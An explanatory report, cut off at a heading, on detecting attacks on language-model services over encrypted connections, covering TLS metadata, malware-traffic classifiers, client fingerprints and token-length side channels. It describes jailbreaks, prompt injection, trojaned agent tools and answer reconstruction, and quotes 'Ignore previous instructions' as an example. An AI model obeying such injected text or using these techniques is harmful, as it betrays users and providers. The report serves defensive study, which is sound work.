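# Detecting attacks on deployed language models over encrypted connections

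## What encryption hides, what stays visible, and how detectors are judged

A deployed language model runs on a provider's servers, and people and programs use it as a service, usually over the internet. A browser, a company's application or an automated agent sends the model text and receives text back. Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that encrypts and authenticates most internet connections, protects these exchanges from eavesdropping and tampering, including an attacker's exchanges with the model. A company that monitors its own network can record that a machine exchanged data with a model provider, when, and roughly how much, but it cannot read the text.

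Defenders can work around encryption in two ways. They can train a machine-learning detector on what encryption leaves visible, mainly packet sizes and timing. Or they can decrypt the traffic somewhere along its route and inspect the text, but then whoever runs the decryption point can read everyone's prompts. Which attacks either approach can catch depends on how a request travels.

### A chat request on the wire

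To send a user's question to the provider, a chat application needs the numerical IP address of the provider's host. It gets the address by looking up the host name in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of names. Traditional DNS queries are unencrypted, so anyone on the network path can read which host the application is about to contact. Encrypted variants such as DNS over HTTPS hide the query from the network, but the company that answers it can still read it.

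The client then connects to the address and starts the TLS handshake, in which the two sides agree on keys. Its first message, the ClientHello, contains a random number, the protocol versions and ciphers that the client supports, and usually a key share, which is the public half of a newly generated key pair. The server replies with a ServerHello, which contains its choice of cipher and its own key share. Each side combines its private half with the other's public half to compute the same secret, from which both derive the encryption keys. An observer who copies both public halves cannot compute that secret. In version 1.3 of the protocol, specified in Rescorla's *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (last revised in July 2026), the two sides encrypt everything after the ServerHello, including the server's certificate, which earlier versions sent unencrypted.

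The ClientHello stays readable. Its most revealing field is the Server Name Indication, which holds the host name, since many sites can share one IP address and the address alone may not identify the site. An observer can also read which application protocols the client offers and its lists of ciphers and extensions, which differ between client programs.

Rescorla's TLS 1.3 standard also removed a key exchange method that some defenders had used to decrypt traffic. In older versions, the client could encrypt the session secret with the server's long-term RSA public key, so a monitoring device with a copy of the private key could decrypt recorded traffic without taking part in the connection. Every remaining public-key exchange has forward secrecy, meaning that someone who later obtains the long-term private key still cannot decrypt past sessions. A monitor that needs the content must now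 take part in the connection or get the session keys from one of its ends.

After the handshake the client sends the prompt. TLS divides the data into records and encrypts each one separately, which hides the content of a record but not its size. The length that an observer reads from the front of a record is

L = n + 1 + p + t

where n is the number of bytes of content, the single byte marks the type of record, p is the padding and t is an authentication tag, 16 bytes long with the usual ciphers. With no padding, the observer subtracts 17 and has the exact length of the content. Padding is optional, and Rescorla leaves its use to applications, warning that robust defences against traffic analysis cost both speed and bandwidth. OpenSSL, one of the most widely used TLS libraries, did not pad records by default when Jeliński (2022), in *TLS1.3 record padding*, raised the subject on a Java developers'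 mailing list. Java's own implementation was then adding exactly 16 zeros to every record. Jeliński proposed to remove them, since padding of constant length conceals nothing. (Connections over QUIC, a newer transport, use the same handshake but encrypt whole packets, so there the observer works from packet sizes.)

An eavesdropper can learn more from an encrypted response than from an encrypted prompt. A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and chat services commonly send each token as it appears. If each token travels in its own record, with a constant amount of formatting, differences in record length match differences in token length. For example, a nine-letter token makes a record six bytes longer than a three-letter token does. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 120 studies of the security of model services,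 describes how Weiss and colleagues exploited this in 2024. They trained a model to turn sequences of packet lengths back into text. It reconstructed 29% of the responses in commercial assistants' traffic and inferred the topic of 55%.

### Hiding the destination as well

Encrypted Client Hello (ECH) hides the host name in the handshake. *TLS Encrypted Client Hello*, a March 2026 standard by Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, describes how it works. The operator of a server that fronts for many sites publishes a public key, normally through DNS. The client writes two ClientHello messages, an inner one that names the real destination and an outer one that names only the shared front. It encrypts the inner message with the published key and places it inside the outer one. The front server decrypts the inner message and uses it to continue the handshake. An observer learns which front the client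 contacted but not which site behind it.

How much this hides depends on how many servers look alike from outside, a group that Rescorla and colleagues call the anonymity set. A site with its own key has an anonymity set of one. The IP address also remains visible, so a provider that uses a dedicated range of addresses can be identified regardless of what the handshake hides. Without encrypted DNS, the client's lookup reveals the server's name before the connection begins.

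So far the host name usually stays readable, because few connections use Encrypted Client Hello (ECH). *The Fragile Privacy of Encrypted Client Hello* (Hajda, Oezdil and colleagues) scanned 13.4 million domains and found ECH active on 8.2% of them in February 2025. Cloudflare accounted for 99.99% of those. OpenSSL still lacked support in early 2026. In July 2026, *A Browser's Perspective* (Mansfeld and Inden) reported from Firefox telemetry that only about 0.3% of TLS handshakes negotiated real ECH. Most of the rest carried a random dummy in the same field, which browsers send so that real ECH does not stand out. These figures describe web browsing, and programs that call a model directly may behave differently.

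Even when ECH and encrypted DNS both work, they hide only domain names. *ProtoTab* (Huang, Li and Yang, 2026) reports that a passive observer can still see generic protocol headers, the order and direction of packets, and the arrival time of each packet. ECH and encrypted DNS don't pad records or delay packets, so streamed answers still leak information through record sizes and packet timing.

### Four places to watch from

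A detector on the network path, at a company's firewall or an internet provider's router, works from this metadata alone. It needs nobody's cooperation and never has access to the text of a prompt, but it misses a good deal of context. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), a study of how a company might find language-model software that its staff run without approval, points out that the network does not show which program opened a connection. The model provider may share its addresses with unrelated services, or the traffic may go to a relay with an innocuous name. Laptops outside the office network do not appear at all.

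A company can read encrypted traffic from its own machines by using a decrypting proxy. It installs a certificate that makes the machines trust the proxy, which then ends the client's TLS connection (known as TLS termination), reads the content, and opens a second connection to the real destination. ECH complicates this, and Rescorla and colleagues mention that companies may disable it by policy on machines they manage. A gateway has the same access, but developers deliberately point their application at it, and it forwards requests to one or more model providers. Both the proxy and the gateway can read prompts, answers, tool calls and the keys that authorise them in any traffic that passes through, so their operators must be trusted. Zhou and colleagues note that a dishonest intermediary could also substitute a cheaper model or overstate the number of tokens used.

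The provider's server has to decrypt the prompt to answer it, so in an ordinary deployment a detector there can read the full text without adding a new decryption point. It can also connect requests across days and accounts, which no single customer can do. However, it can't see what happens on the customer's side, where a tool running on a user's laptop can read files and contact other machines. The provider learns only what comes back in the next prompt.

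The remaining place to run a detector is inside a trusted execution environment, protected hardware that isolates a computation so that even the machine's operator cannot read it. The hardware can issue an attestation, a signed statement of which code is running, which the client can check before sending anything. A detector there reads the whole text, while the provider's staff see only what the code releases. Customers can use this setup only if the provider offers it.

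### The attacks and the traces they leave

In *LLM in the Middle*, a systematic review of 198 works, Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025) found that systems built on language models face the same threats as ordinary software, as well as new ones. Seven kinds of attack matter here.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce what its provider trained it to refuse. It may be an invented story, a conversation that escalates by small steps, or a string of characters found by automated search. Zhou and colleagues cite one search method, developed on open models, whose strings then worked on GPT-3.5 in 86.6% of attempts and on GPT-4 in 46.9%. Those models are old now, but the figures illustrate that an attack can transfer to a model whose internals the attacker never saw. A detector that can read the text can look for a jailbreak directly, but one on the network path can use only side effects,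 such as an odd prompt length or the short answers that refusals tend to be.

In prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in material that the model will read for someone else, such as a web page or an email. This works because the developer's instructions, the user's question and the retrieved material all reach the model as one sequence of tokens, and current models have no mechanism that enforces a boundary between them. The injected text is readable at a proxy or at the provider, but a detector there still has to distinguish it from legitimate content. The effects of an attack may be visible even where the text is not. For example, if the attacker hijacks an agent (a model that plans and acts through software tools), the agent might send data to an address it has no reason to contact for its task.

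Attackers can also target agents through trojaned tools, which do their advertised job but may also steal files. Agents commonly find and call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. Canale and Soulis describe how a local MCP tool runs as a process on the user's machine, with the user's permissions, and exchanges messages with the agent over streams inside that machine. Those messages never cross the network. Any connections that the tool opens itself do cross the network, and a proxy can read them if they pass through it.

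Someone who wants to copy a model can question it at length and train another model on the answers. Some interfaces have also returned the probabilities of tokens along with the text. Zhou and colleagues report that Carlini and colleagues used these probabilities to recover one layer of OpenAI production models for under $20. Each query looks ordinary on its own, so detecting the attack requires examining thousands of queries together, which the provider is best placed to do. To an observer on the network path, the attacker's traffic looks like that of a customer who uses the model heavily.

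An intruder steals a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, by copying the files out of the provider's systems. Metadata may be more useful for detecting this theft than for detecting any other attack on the list. A model of one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte, and moving that over a connection of 100 megabits per second takes about 22 hours. Encryption does not hide a transfer that large, although a patient intruder can slow it down or split it up.

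An attacker with stolen credentials uses someone else's account or access key, usually from a machine outside the victim's network. A detector on that network then has no traffic to examine. The provider may notice a new IP address, unfamiliar client software in the handshake, or a sudden change in volume.

Someone on the network path can also spy on users, as the reconstruction of streamed answers showed. A passive listener sends nothing, so no detector can find it, and the defence has to change the traffic itself. In a related attack, one customer of a service tests guesses about other customers' prompts by timing the replies. This is possible because some providers store the processed opening of a prompt and reuse it, which makes replies faster when an opening is repeated. According to Zhou and colleagues, an audit of 17 providers in late 2024 detected such caching at eight, seven of which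 shared the cache between users. Unlike a passive listener, this attacker has to send probes, which the provider can count.

Apart from weight theft, stolen credentials and eavesdropping, these attacks depend on what a piece of text or code means or does. Zhou and colleagues tabulate 25 classes of attack with the access that each requires, and in 15 of them the attacker only needs to be able to send the service text or plant content that it will read. The central difficulty of detection over encrypted connections is that the harm lies in the meaning, which TLS hides. For example, "Ignore previous instructions" and "Explain photosynthesis to me" are both 28 characters long. Inside otherwise identical requests without padding, they produce records of the same length, so their length cannot distinguish them. A metadata detector therefore depends on the attack changing something else, such as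 the length of the answer or the number of attempts. Zhou and colleagues describe one injection that plants decoy puzzles in retrieved pages. It slowed reasoning models by up to 46 times on one set of questions, which should be obvious from packet timing.

### Measuring a detector

Detectors learn in two main ways. A supervised classifier trains on labeled examples of attacks and benign traffic and learns to tell them apart. It tends to do well on the kinds of attack it trained on but can miss new ones. An anomaly detector trains only on normal traffic and flags departures from it, so it can in principle catch an attack that nobody has described. It will also flag harmless changes, such as a software update or a new employee with unusual hours.

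Fixed rules about behaviour can also raise false alarms. Canale and Soulis tested two rules for detecting agents from the pattern of their processes and connections. They paired agents with benign twins, which were the same programs connected to a service unrelated to AI, and both rules flagged every twin. Their own detector, which also used the identity of the remote service, flagged none. The test was small and ran on one workstation, but it is relevant to ECH and relays because both hide the identity that let the detector tell agents from their twins.

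The usual measures of performance all come from four counts. Take an invented test with 100 attacks and 900 benign items:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Attacks | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Benign items | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Recall is the share of real attacks that a detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of benign items it wrongly flags, and precision is the share of flagged items that are real attacks. A detector that flags 90 of 100 attacks and 45 of 900 benign items has 90% recall, a 5% false positive rate, and about 67% precision (90 of 135 flagged items). Unlike the other two measures, precision depends on the base rate, which is the share of attacks among all the items the detector examines, and it falls as attacks become rarer.

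Plain accuracy, the share of all items that the detector gets right, is 94.5% in this test, but a detector that never flagged anything would score 90%. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the success rates on the two groups. This detector's balanced accuracy is (90% + 95%)/2, or 92.5%, compared with 50% for one that never flags anything.

These numbers hold for one threshold. Most detectors give each item a score, and the operator sets the threshold a score must reach to raise an alarm. Lowering it catches more attacks but also flags more benign traffic. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) summarises performance over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign item, counting ties as half, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Two detectors with the same AUROC can still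 differ greatly at the very low false positive rates needed on a busy network. Recall at a stated false positive rate is therefore more useful to the people who answer the alarms.

Any of these scores can be misleading if the experiment contains data leakage, which means the model can recognise test examples from a clue that would be absent in real use. For example, if all the attacks in a dataset came from one laboratory machine, a classifier can score almost perfectly by learning that machine's IP address. Huang and colleagues report that representative models for classifying encrypted traffic lost more than 20 percentage points of accuracy when earlier researchers controlled for such leaks.

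Metadata remained informative after that correction. Huang and colleagues withheld addresses, host names and other identifying fields, kept 23 columns of header and timing data from the first 20 packets of each connection, and trained a model to identify which of 41 websites the connection belonged to. It reached a macro-F1 of 89.3%, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall for each site, averaged equally over the sites. However, the test included only connections to those 41 sites, and none of the traffic was disguised to look like another site's.

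## Finding malware in TLS traffic without decrypting it

The idea of detecting attacks from metadata alone is older than today's language models, and the best-documented early case concerns malware. Malware usually contacts a server to get instructions or deliver stolen data. If it uses TLS, a detector at a company's firewall can't read the messages. In *Deciphering Malware's use of TLS (without Decryption)*, Anderson, Paul and McGrew (2016), who worked at the network equipment maker Cisco, tested whether a detector could recognise malware's connections anyway.

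The tools of the time offered little help because most searched packets for known strings. Anderson and colleagues found that 3,307 of the 3,437 rules in a popular detection set inspected packet contents. Only 48 dealt with TLS specifically. Six of those detected malware, all by looking for strings in self-signed certificates, which a server's operator issues without any recognised authority. About 10% of the malware samples in the Cisco data used TLS, and the researchers expected that share to grow.

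### From packets to features

The researchers treated each TLS connection, or flow, as one item to classify. They recorded its duration, its ports, and the number of bytes and packets in each direction. Network equipment commonly exports this data already, but it contains little information about how the exchange progresses over time.

To capture that, the researchers took the sizes of the first 50 packets that carried data and sorted them into bins 150 bytes wide. They then counted how often a packet in one bin followed a packet in another, and converted the counts to proportions:

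A(i, j) = (moves from bin i to bin j) / (all moves out of bin i)

For example, packets of 100, 1,400, 1,400 and 200 bytes fall in bins 0, 9, 9 and 1. Bin 9 is followed once by bin 9 and once by bin 1, so the row for bin 9 has 0.5 in each of those columns. The researchers built a second table in the same way from the time gaps between packets, and used each entry in both tables as a feature.

They also counted how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurred in the flow. Good encryption makes all values about equally common, so any unevenness must come from something else, such as the readable handshake or badly implemented padding.

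The last set of features came from the handshake. Across all their data, the researchers saw clients offer 176 different cipher suites (combinations of encryption algorithms) and 21 different extensions. For each flow, they recorded a one for every cipher suite and extension the client offered and a zero for every one it didn't. They also recorded the length of the client's public key, for a total of 198 handshake features. These features ignore the order in which a client lists its options, a detail that became important for the fingerprints described below.

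Later that year, *Identifying Encrypted Malware Traffic with Contextual Flow Data* (Anderson and McGrew, 2016) added information from outside the encrypted connection. The method linked each flow to its DNS lookup and to the headers of any unencrypted web requests the same machine made within a five-minute window. This significantly improved detection at a threshold where the share of false alarms rounded to 0.00%. Anderson and McGrew also checked the false positive rate on a separate real-world dataset.

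The added context is not always available. *Unsupervised Detection and Clustering of Malicious TLS Flows* (2021) points out that some malware families make no unencrypted web requests and connect to an IP address without using a domain name. Encrypted DNS has since made lookups harder to observe.

### Training data and results

The malicious traffic in the first Cisco study came from a commercial sandbox, an isolated machine that runs suspicious programs and records what they do. Between August 2015 and May 2016, the sandbox ran each sample for five minutes on Windows XP. The researchers kept only samples that at least four antivirus products had identified as malicious. For benign traffic, they recorded eight days of traffic in May and June 2016 on a company network with about 500 active users. They extracted the features with their own software, which Cisco describes as an open-source tool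 called Joy.

The classifier was a logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the flow is malicious. The researchers added a penalty on the total size of the weights, which pushes many of them to zero so the model uses fewer features. A support vector machine, which is a more complex model, gave no statistically significant improvement.

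The main test used 225,740 malicious and 225,000 benign flows. The researchers divided the flows into ten parts, trained on nine, tested on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested on every part. They reported accuracy, and also recall at a strict threshold that allowed one false alarm for every 10,000 correct ones:

| Features | Accuracy | Recall at the strict threshold | Same, without Windows XP handshakes |
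|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Totals, packet sequences and byte counts | 98.9% | 1.3% | 0.9% |
| Handshake only | 98.2% | 63.8% | 59.1% |
| All of these | 99.6% | 92.8% | 87.2% |

Without handshake data, the classifier missed almost all the malware at a threshold that an operator could tolerate, although its accuracy was nearly as high as the full classifier's. Most of the useful signal was therefore in the handshake data, which TLS had left readable.

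The strict threshold is also less strict than it sounds, because half of the test flows were malicious. The full classifier caught about 209,500 malicious flows, so it could wrongly flag about 21 of the 225,000 benign ones, a false positive rate of roughly 0.009%. At that rate, the detector would raise about 17 false alarms a day on the company's network, which carried about 187,500 TLS flows daily. If one infected machine made ten malicious connections in a day, the detector would catch about nine, and roughly two thirds of that day's alarms would be false.

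The last column of the table addresses the possibility that a classifier scores well by recognising the sandbox's operating system. All the malware ran on Windows XP, while most machines on the company network ran Windows 7. About 40% of the malicious flows offered exactly the cipher list of Windows XP's built-in TLS library, compared with 0.4% of the company's flows. When Anderson and colleagues removed these flows and trained again, recall fell by less than six percentage points. That is reassuring, but sandbox and office traffic can still differ in other ways, such as packet timing, which depends on the network as well as on the program.

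After that correction, the remaining difference was largely the age of the software. Nearly all the malicious flows offered old, weak ciphers such as RC4, and the only extension they consistently included was a nearly mandatory one. Almost half of the company's clients sent up to nine extensions. The most common handshakes in the office matched then-current browsers, while malware often matched Opera 12 or old versions of the Tor anonymity software. Malware that used an up-to-date library would not stand out in this way.

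In a second experiment, the researchers trained the classifier on malware from August and September 2015 and tested it on 18 families recorded over the following eight months. With all features, it detected at least 95.7% of the flows from each of 17 families, but only 78.5% of those from Dridex. Dridex offered stronger ciphers and used several client configurations. Without handshake features, the classifier detected 16.5% of Dridex flows. Virlock used a single outdated configuration in all 12,847 of its flows, and every version of the classifier detected all of them.

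After examining Dridex by hand, the researchers noticed that its servers often used self-signed certificates. When they added this as a feature, recall on Dridex rose to 97.9%. However, they chose the feature after seeing the classifier fail on the test data, so the new figure probably overstates how well the detector would handle the next unfamiliar family. TLS 1.3 encrypts the server's certificate, so a passive observer can no longer check whether it is self-signed.

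*Unsupervised Detection and Clustering of Malicious TLS Flows* argues that a single detector for all malware families tends to draw its boundary too loosely, which causes errors, because the families use TLS in very different ways. Such a detector also does not show the analyst which other malicious flows resemble the one it flagged.

*Machine Learning for Encrypted Malware Traffic Classification* (Anderson and McGrew, 2017) attributes the slow success of such detectors in practice to inaccurate labels and traffic that keeps changing. For example, malware running in a sandbox may contact google.com just to check that it is online, and the sandbox labels that connection malicious along with the rest. Traffic changes because browsers, servers and malware all receive updates, so a model trained on last year's traffic gradually stops matching this year's.

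One study compared six algorithms on millions of TLS sessions, collected over 12 months from a sandbox and two large company networks. Random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, did best, but the choice of features mattered much more than the algorithm. A simple linear model with features suggested by experts easily beat a random forest with standard features.

### Client fingerprints

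Analysts can also use the same handshake fields without machine learning. A client fingerprint condenses the ClientHello into a short label that they can search for, share or block.

JA3, a method published by engineers at Salesforce, takes five items from the client's opening TLS message: the TLS version, the ciphers, the extensions, the supported elliptic curves and their point formats. It writes them as one string of numbers and runs the string through MD5, a hash function that turns any input into 32 characters. According to software documentation on pkg.go.dev, JA3 keeps the extensions in the order the client sent them and leaves out GREASE values, meaningless placeholders that some clients insert to check that servers tolerate unfamiliar options.

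A JA3 value is a hash that depends on the order of a client's TLS extensions, and browsers began to shuffle that order for each connection. Any change to the input of a hash produces a completely different output, and a client with 15 extensions can arrange them in about 1.3 trillion ways. A single browser could therefore produce a new JA3 value almost every time it connected, so a list of known values was of little use for recognising it.

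An obvious fix is to sort the extensions before hashing. Stamus Networks, a security company, acknowledged that this works but pointed out that sorting discards the original order of the extensions, which can help distinguish programs that don't shuffle them.

JA4, which the company FoxIO introduced in 2023, discards the order of ciphers and extensions but adds other information. Peakhour's *What is JA4 and JA4+ Fingerprinting?* lists its three parts: a readable section, a shortened hash of the sorted ciphers and a shortened hash of the sorted extensions. A readable section of "t13d1516h2", for example, means a TCP connection, TLS 1.3, a host name in the handshake, 15 ciphers, 16 extensions and a preference for HTTP/2. Cloudflare's *Advancing Threat Intelligence* notes that JA3 did not include the application protocol. JA4 also works for QUIC connections, which, according to APNIC's *JA4+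 network fingerprinting* (2023), could make up half the traffic of an organisation that relies heavily on Google products. Encrypted Client Hello doesn't fully prevent fingerprinting, because the outer ClientHello remains readable.

A fingerprint identifies a TLS library and its settings, but not the person or even the program using them. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) measured the fingerprints of web agents, which are language models that browse websites, and found 21 distinct JA4 values. A single tool could produce several of them, depending on the transport protocol and whether it was resuming an earlier session. Software updates can also change the fingerprint. Firefox 136 and Firefox 147.0.1 had different values because of one extension.

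This limits what a model provider can conclude about a caller. If a customer's script and a thief's script use the same version of a popular Python library with its default settings, their fingerprints will match. If an account's fingerprint changes, someone may have stolen the access key, or the customer may have updated the library or bought a new laptop. When a company routes its requests through a decrypting proxy or a gateway, the provider sees the fingerprint of that intermediary and learns nothing from the handshake about the program behind it.

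A company trying to find which of its machines call a model has a similar problem, because the fingerprint describes the client and not the service it contacts. Canale and Soulis note that most agents and developer kits let a user switch from a provider to a relay by changing one setting. The program would then make nearly the same handshake with a different host.

Fingerprints are more informative when they contradict other information about the client. *When Handshakes Tell the Truth* (2026) describes a client that identifies itself as Chrome on an iPhone but whose handshake comes from a different library, which is a strong sign of automation or impersonation. The client identifies itself in an encrypted HTTP header, so only the server or a decrypting proxy can compare that header with the handshake. An observer on the network path can use a weaker method that Anderson and colleagues suggested,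 keeping a profile of the client software on each machine and looking closer when a handshake is unfamiliar.

An attacker can also copy a browser's handshake. Anderson and colleagues considered this possible but laborious, because the attacker has to update the copy for each new browser version, and a connection will probably fail if the client offers a cipher it can't use. A fingerprint that matches a browser's therefore doesn't prove that the browser made the connection.

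### Retests of newer classifiers

After the Cisco studies, many researchers stopped designing features by hand and instead trained neural networks on raw packet bytes. Reported accuracies were very high, with one well-known model, ET-BERT, scoring above 97% from the bytes of a single encrypted packet. Such results were hard to reconcile with modern encryption, which should make encrypted bytes indistinguishable from random ones.

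In *SoK*, a systematization of knowledge (a paper that reviews and tests existing work in a field), Wickramasinghe, Shaghaghi and colleagues (2025) looked for the explanation, starting with the datasets. Most of the studies they reviewed relied on traffic recorded before 2018, and much of it was unencrypted. They classed 98.9% of sessions as unencrypted in ISCXVPN2016, a common test set for recognising applications, and 94.7% in USTC-TFC2016, which contains malware and benign traffic. For comparison, Chrome loaded more than 93% of web pages over encrypted connections in October 2024.

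The audit looked for protocols such as TLS and QUIC, so it may have counted sessions with other kinds of encryption as unencrypted. Even so, a high score on these datasets is weak evidence that a model can classify TLS traffic. Some of the encrypted sessions used RC4 and other ciphers that current standards have abandoned.

Wickramasinghe and colleagues also identified several clues that let a model recognise the recording instead of learning how the traffic behaves. IP addresses, hardware addresses and port numbers are the simplest. The host name in the handshake is a more direct clue, because researchers often use it to label the data. A model that reads more than about 700 bytes from the start of a session will generally have that name in its input.

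Splitting one session between the training and test sets causes a less obvious leak. Each TCP connection numbers its bytes from a random starting point, and the number grows as data flows. A session that starts at 3,141,500,000 reaches 3,141,550,000 after 50,000 bytes, so the leading digits stay the same. The model can use those digits to match test packets to training packets from the same session, which makes it appear to recognise the website. The identification number and checksum in each packet's IP header can leak in similar ways, and TCP timestamps can reveal when the traffic was recorded. None of the studies in the review masked these fields.

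To measure the effect, the researchers ran 348 experiments on ET-BERT and another leading model, YaTC. In each one, they hid or randomised chosen parts of the input and retrained the model. The models had to tell ten websites apart, using two datasets of TLS 1.3 traffic. The researchers built one of the datasets, CipherSpectrum, by having scripts visit 40 sites.

Hiding only addresses and ports reduced ET-BERT's accuracy from 96% to 51% and YaTC's from 90% to 62%, averaged over the various ways of dividing the traffic. When the researchers prepared each model's input as its developers had proposed, removing all the suspect clues lowered ET-BERT's accuracy from 91% to 59% and YaTC's from 93% to 68%. Hiding the host name made surprisingly little difference, partly because its position in the ClientHello varies between browsers and it often fell outside the bytes that the model read.

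Huang and colleagues describe a related retest by Zhao and colleagues, also from 2025. Zhao and colleagues kept all the packets of a flow on the same side of the split, removed IP addresses, and kept the pretrained part of the model fixed. Under these conditions one model, Pcap-Encoder, reached a macro-F1 of only 13.0% on a task with 120 websites.

### What signal survives

Several of the reviewed studies had claimed that imperfections in encryption leave patterns in the encrypted bytes. Wickramasinghe and colleagues tested this by giving the models only encrypted content. ET-BERT identified the right website 12% of the time and YaTC 30%, while random guessing among the ten sites would give 10%. Both scores stayed the same when the researchers replaced the encrypted bytes with random ones of the same length. When they set every byte to the same value, YaTC improved to 39%.

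YaTC was evidently using the length of the data, which became easier to detect once the noise was gone. ET-BERT couldn't use length because its input format doesn't preserve packet boundaries. This result also casts doubt on the byte counts in the original Cisco detector. With current ciphers, those counts can describe only the unencrypted parts of a connection, and TLS 1.3 leaves fewer parts unencrypted.

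Packet sizes, directions and timing remain useful. Huang and colleagues' classifier, which had no access to addresses or host names, relied heavily on timing. In one version of the model, removing the time gaps between packets from the input cut macro-F1 on CipherSpectrum from 51.8% to 25.6%. The classifier also needed more than the opening exchange, scoring 24.3% with the first three packets and 83.7% with the first ten, by which point the client and server had begun to exchange application data. *When Handshakes Go Dark* (2026) likewise found that the useful signal in strongly encrypted website traffic comes mainly from the sequence of packets. In the malware traffic it tested, which was only weakly encrypted, the signal was mostly in the bytes. A model that does well on such malware data may therefore lose much of its advantage when malware adopts modern TLS.

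Even a genuine signal may not work on another network. In *One Task to Rule Them All*, Akbari, Zhou and colleagues (2025) examined classifiers that use only sizes, directions and timing. They first trained each of three published methods on data from the others' studies. A method for recognising websites visited through Tor scored 98% on its own dataset and 71% on ordinary TLS traffic from the telecoms company Orange.

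Much of the difference came from the length of the recordings. Every trace in the Tor dataset had at least 50 packets, while about three quarters of the Orange connections had fewer. When the researchers limited the method to the first 50 packets of each Tor trace, its accuracy on its own dataset dropped to 64%.

They then ran a more realistic test on two large collections of TLS traffic from October 2021, one from a Czech academic network with half a million users and the other from Orange in a different country. The researchers matched the features and chose the same 25 online services in both, so that a model trained on one network could be tested on the other. XGBoost, a decision-tree model, fell from 93% accuracy on Czech traffic to 23% on Orange traffic. A transformer, the type of neural network that also underlies language models, fell from 91% to 28%. Scaling its inputs differently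 raised the transformer's accuracy on Orange traffic to 35%, the best result in the transfer test. Training on Orange and testing on the Czech network gave only slightly better results.

All of these scores are well above the 4% expected from guessing among 25 services, so the models had learned something general, but much of what they had learned was specific to one network. Ageing data can't explain the fall, because the two collections dated from the same month and the models still did well on the Czech test set, which came from later days than the training set. Huang and colleagues got their 89.3% by training and testing within one dataset, and they acknowledge that they did not test transfer to another network.

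The experiments by Wickramasinghe and colleagues and Akbari and colleagues tested how well classifiers identify websites, applications and online services rather than malicious traffic, but there are good reasons to expect similar problems in malware detection. A malware detector often gets its malicious examples from a sandbox and its benign ones from an office, as in the Cisco study, so it can learn to recognize differences between the two places instead of signs of malware. According to Akbari and colleagues, Beltiukov and colleagues tried to avoid this problem when collecting malware-detection data. They trained a model, examined what it had learned, found that it was relying on irrelevant clues, and had to collect the data again three times. Before relying on a detector's published figures, a company would need to test it on its own traffic, including enough ordinary days to count the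 false alarms.

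## Whisper Leak: inferring the topic of an encrypted chat from packet sizes and timing

An eavesdropper can use packet sizes and timing to work out what someone is asking a language model about. The provider streams the answer in many small pieces, so a chat produces many packets to measure. Packet sizes and timing remained informative after researchers removed misleading clues from traffic datasets.

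### From words to record lengths

In a streamed answer, the length of each encrypted message increases with the length of its text, because formatting and encryption add a roughly constant number of bytes.

Cloudflare's *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products* gives a real example from March 2024. Its engineers asked a model about Portugal and recorded the encrypted reply. The packet with the first token, "Port", was 95 bytes long, and the packet with the second, "ug", was 93. Each packet was therefore 91 bytes longer than its text. With the same overhead, the sentence "I need more details about your rash." would produce these packets:

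| Token | I | need | more | details | about | your | rash | . |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Characters, including the space before | 1 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Packet length in bytes | 92 | 96 | 96 | 99 | 97 | 96 | 96 | 92 |

An eavesdropper can find the length of every token by subtracting 91 from each packet's size. Because a word's token usually includes the space before it, even "a" is two characters long in the middle of a sentence. One-character tokens are therefore almost always punctuation, so they show roughly where sentences end.

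The eavesdropper needs context to identify words from their lengths. "More" and "some" both have four letters, and a sentence missing one four-letter noun and one five-letter noun can be completed grammatically in nearly 800,000 ways.

Timing leaks information because some text takes less computation to generate than other text. Many providers use speculative decoding, in which a small model or a lookup table guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks all the guesses in one step. Several tokens come out together if the guesses are right, but only one if they are wrong. Predictable phrases therefore arrive in larger bursts than surprising ones.

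Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024), in *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, tested how much these bursts reveal. They asked a model 50 medical questions over a connection of more than 1,500 miles and trained a classifier to identify each question from the encrypted reply. Using packet sizes, the classifier was right 77.6% of the time when the model's answers varied little, and 24% of the time when the model was set to answer more randomly. Guessing would be right 2% of the time. Using arrival times alone, the classifier was right at most 14.4% of the time, because network delays distorted them. Padding every token to the same length did not stop the leak, because packet sizes still revealed the number of tokens in each burst.

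### Reconstructing answers from token lengths

Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, treated the eavesdropper's problem as translation and trained two copies of T5, an open language model, to turn lists of token lengths into English. One copy reconstructed the first sentence of an answer, and the other reconstructed each later sentence, using its guess at the preceding one as context. They trained on more than half a million GPT-4 answers, which contain recurring phrases that the attack could learn. Training on general web text instead reduced the success rate from 53% to 5%.

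On 10,000 test answers, the attack closely reconstructed 27% of opening sentences and inferred the topic of 53%. (Zhou and colleagues cite 29% and 55%, which are from an earlier version of the study.) Over whole answers, it inferred the topic 38% of the time and closely reconstructed about 9%. For questions on topics outside the training data, the success rate on opening sentences was 28%.

The standard for success was also fairly loose. The researchers scored how closely each reconstruction matched the original in meaning, from −1 to 1, and counted any score above 0.5 as a success. They chose this threshold because most of the 100 people they surveyed thought such reconstructions captured the content. One original sentence warned that alcohol can harm "liver function". The reconstruction had "sleep patterns" instead and still counted as a success. An eavesdropper would have learned that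 the chat was about alcohol and health, but would have had the wrong complaint and no way to check it. Cloudflare reproduced the researchers' examples but found that accuracy varied widely with other models and answers.

The attack also worked on recorded traffic from real services. It succeeded on 38% of opening sentences from ChatGPT in a browser, but only 18% of those from OpenAI's programming interface (API), which at the time sent tokens in pairs. This suggested that providers could protect users by grouping tokens or hiding their lengths, and several providers soon did one or the other.

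### The Whisper Leak experiment

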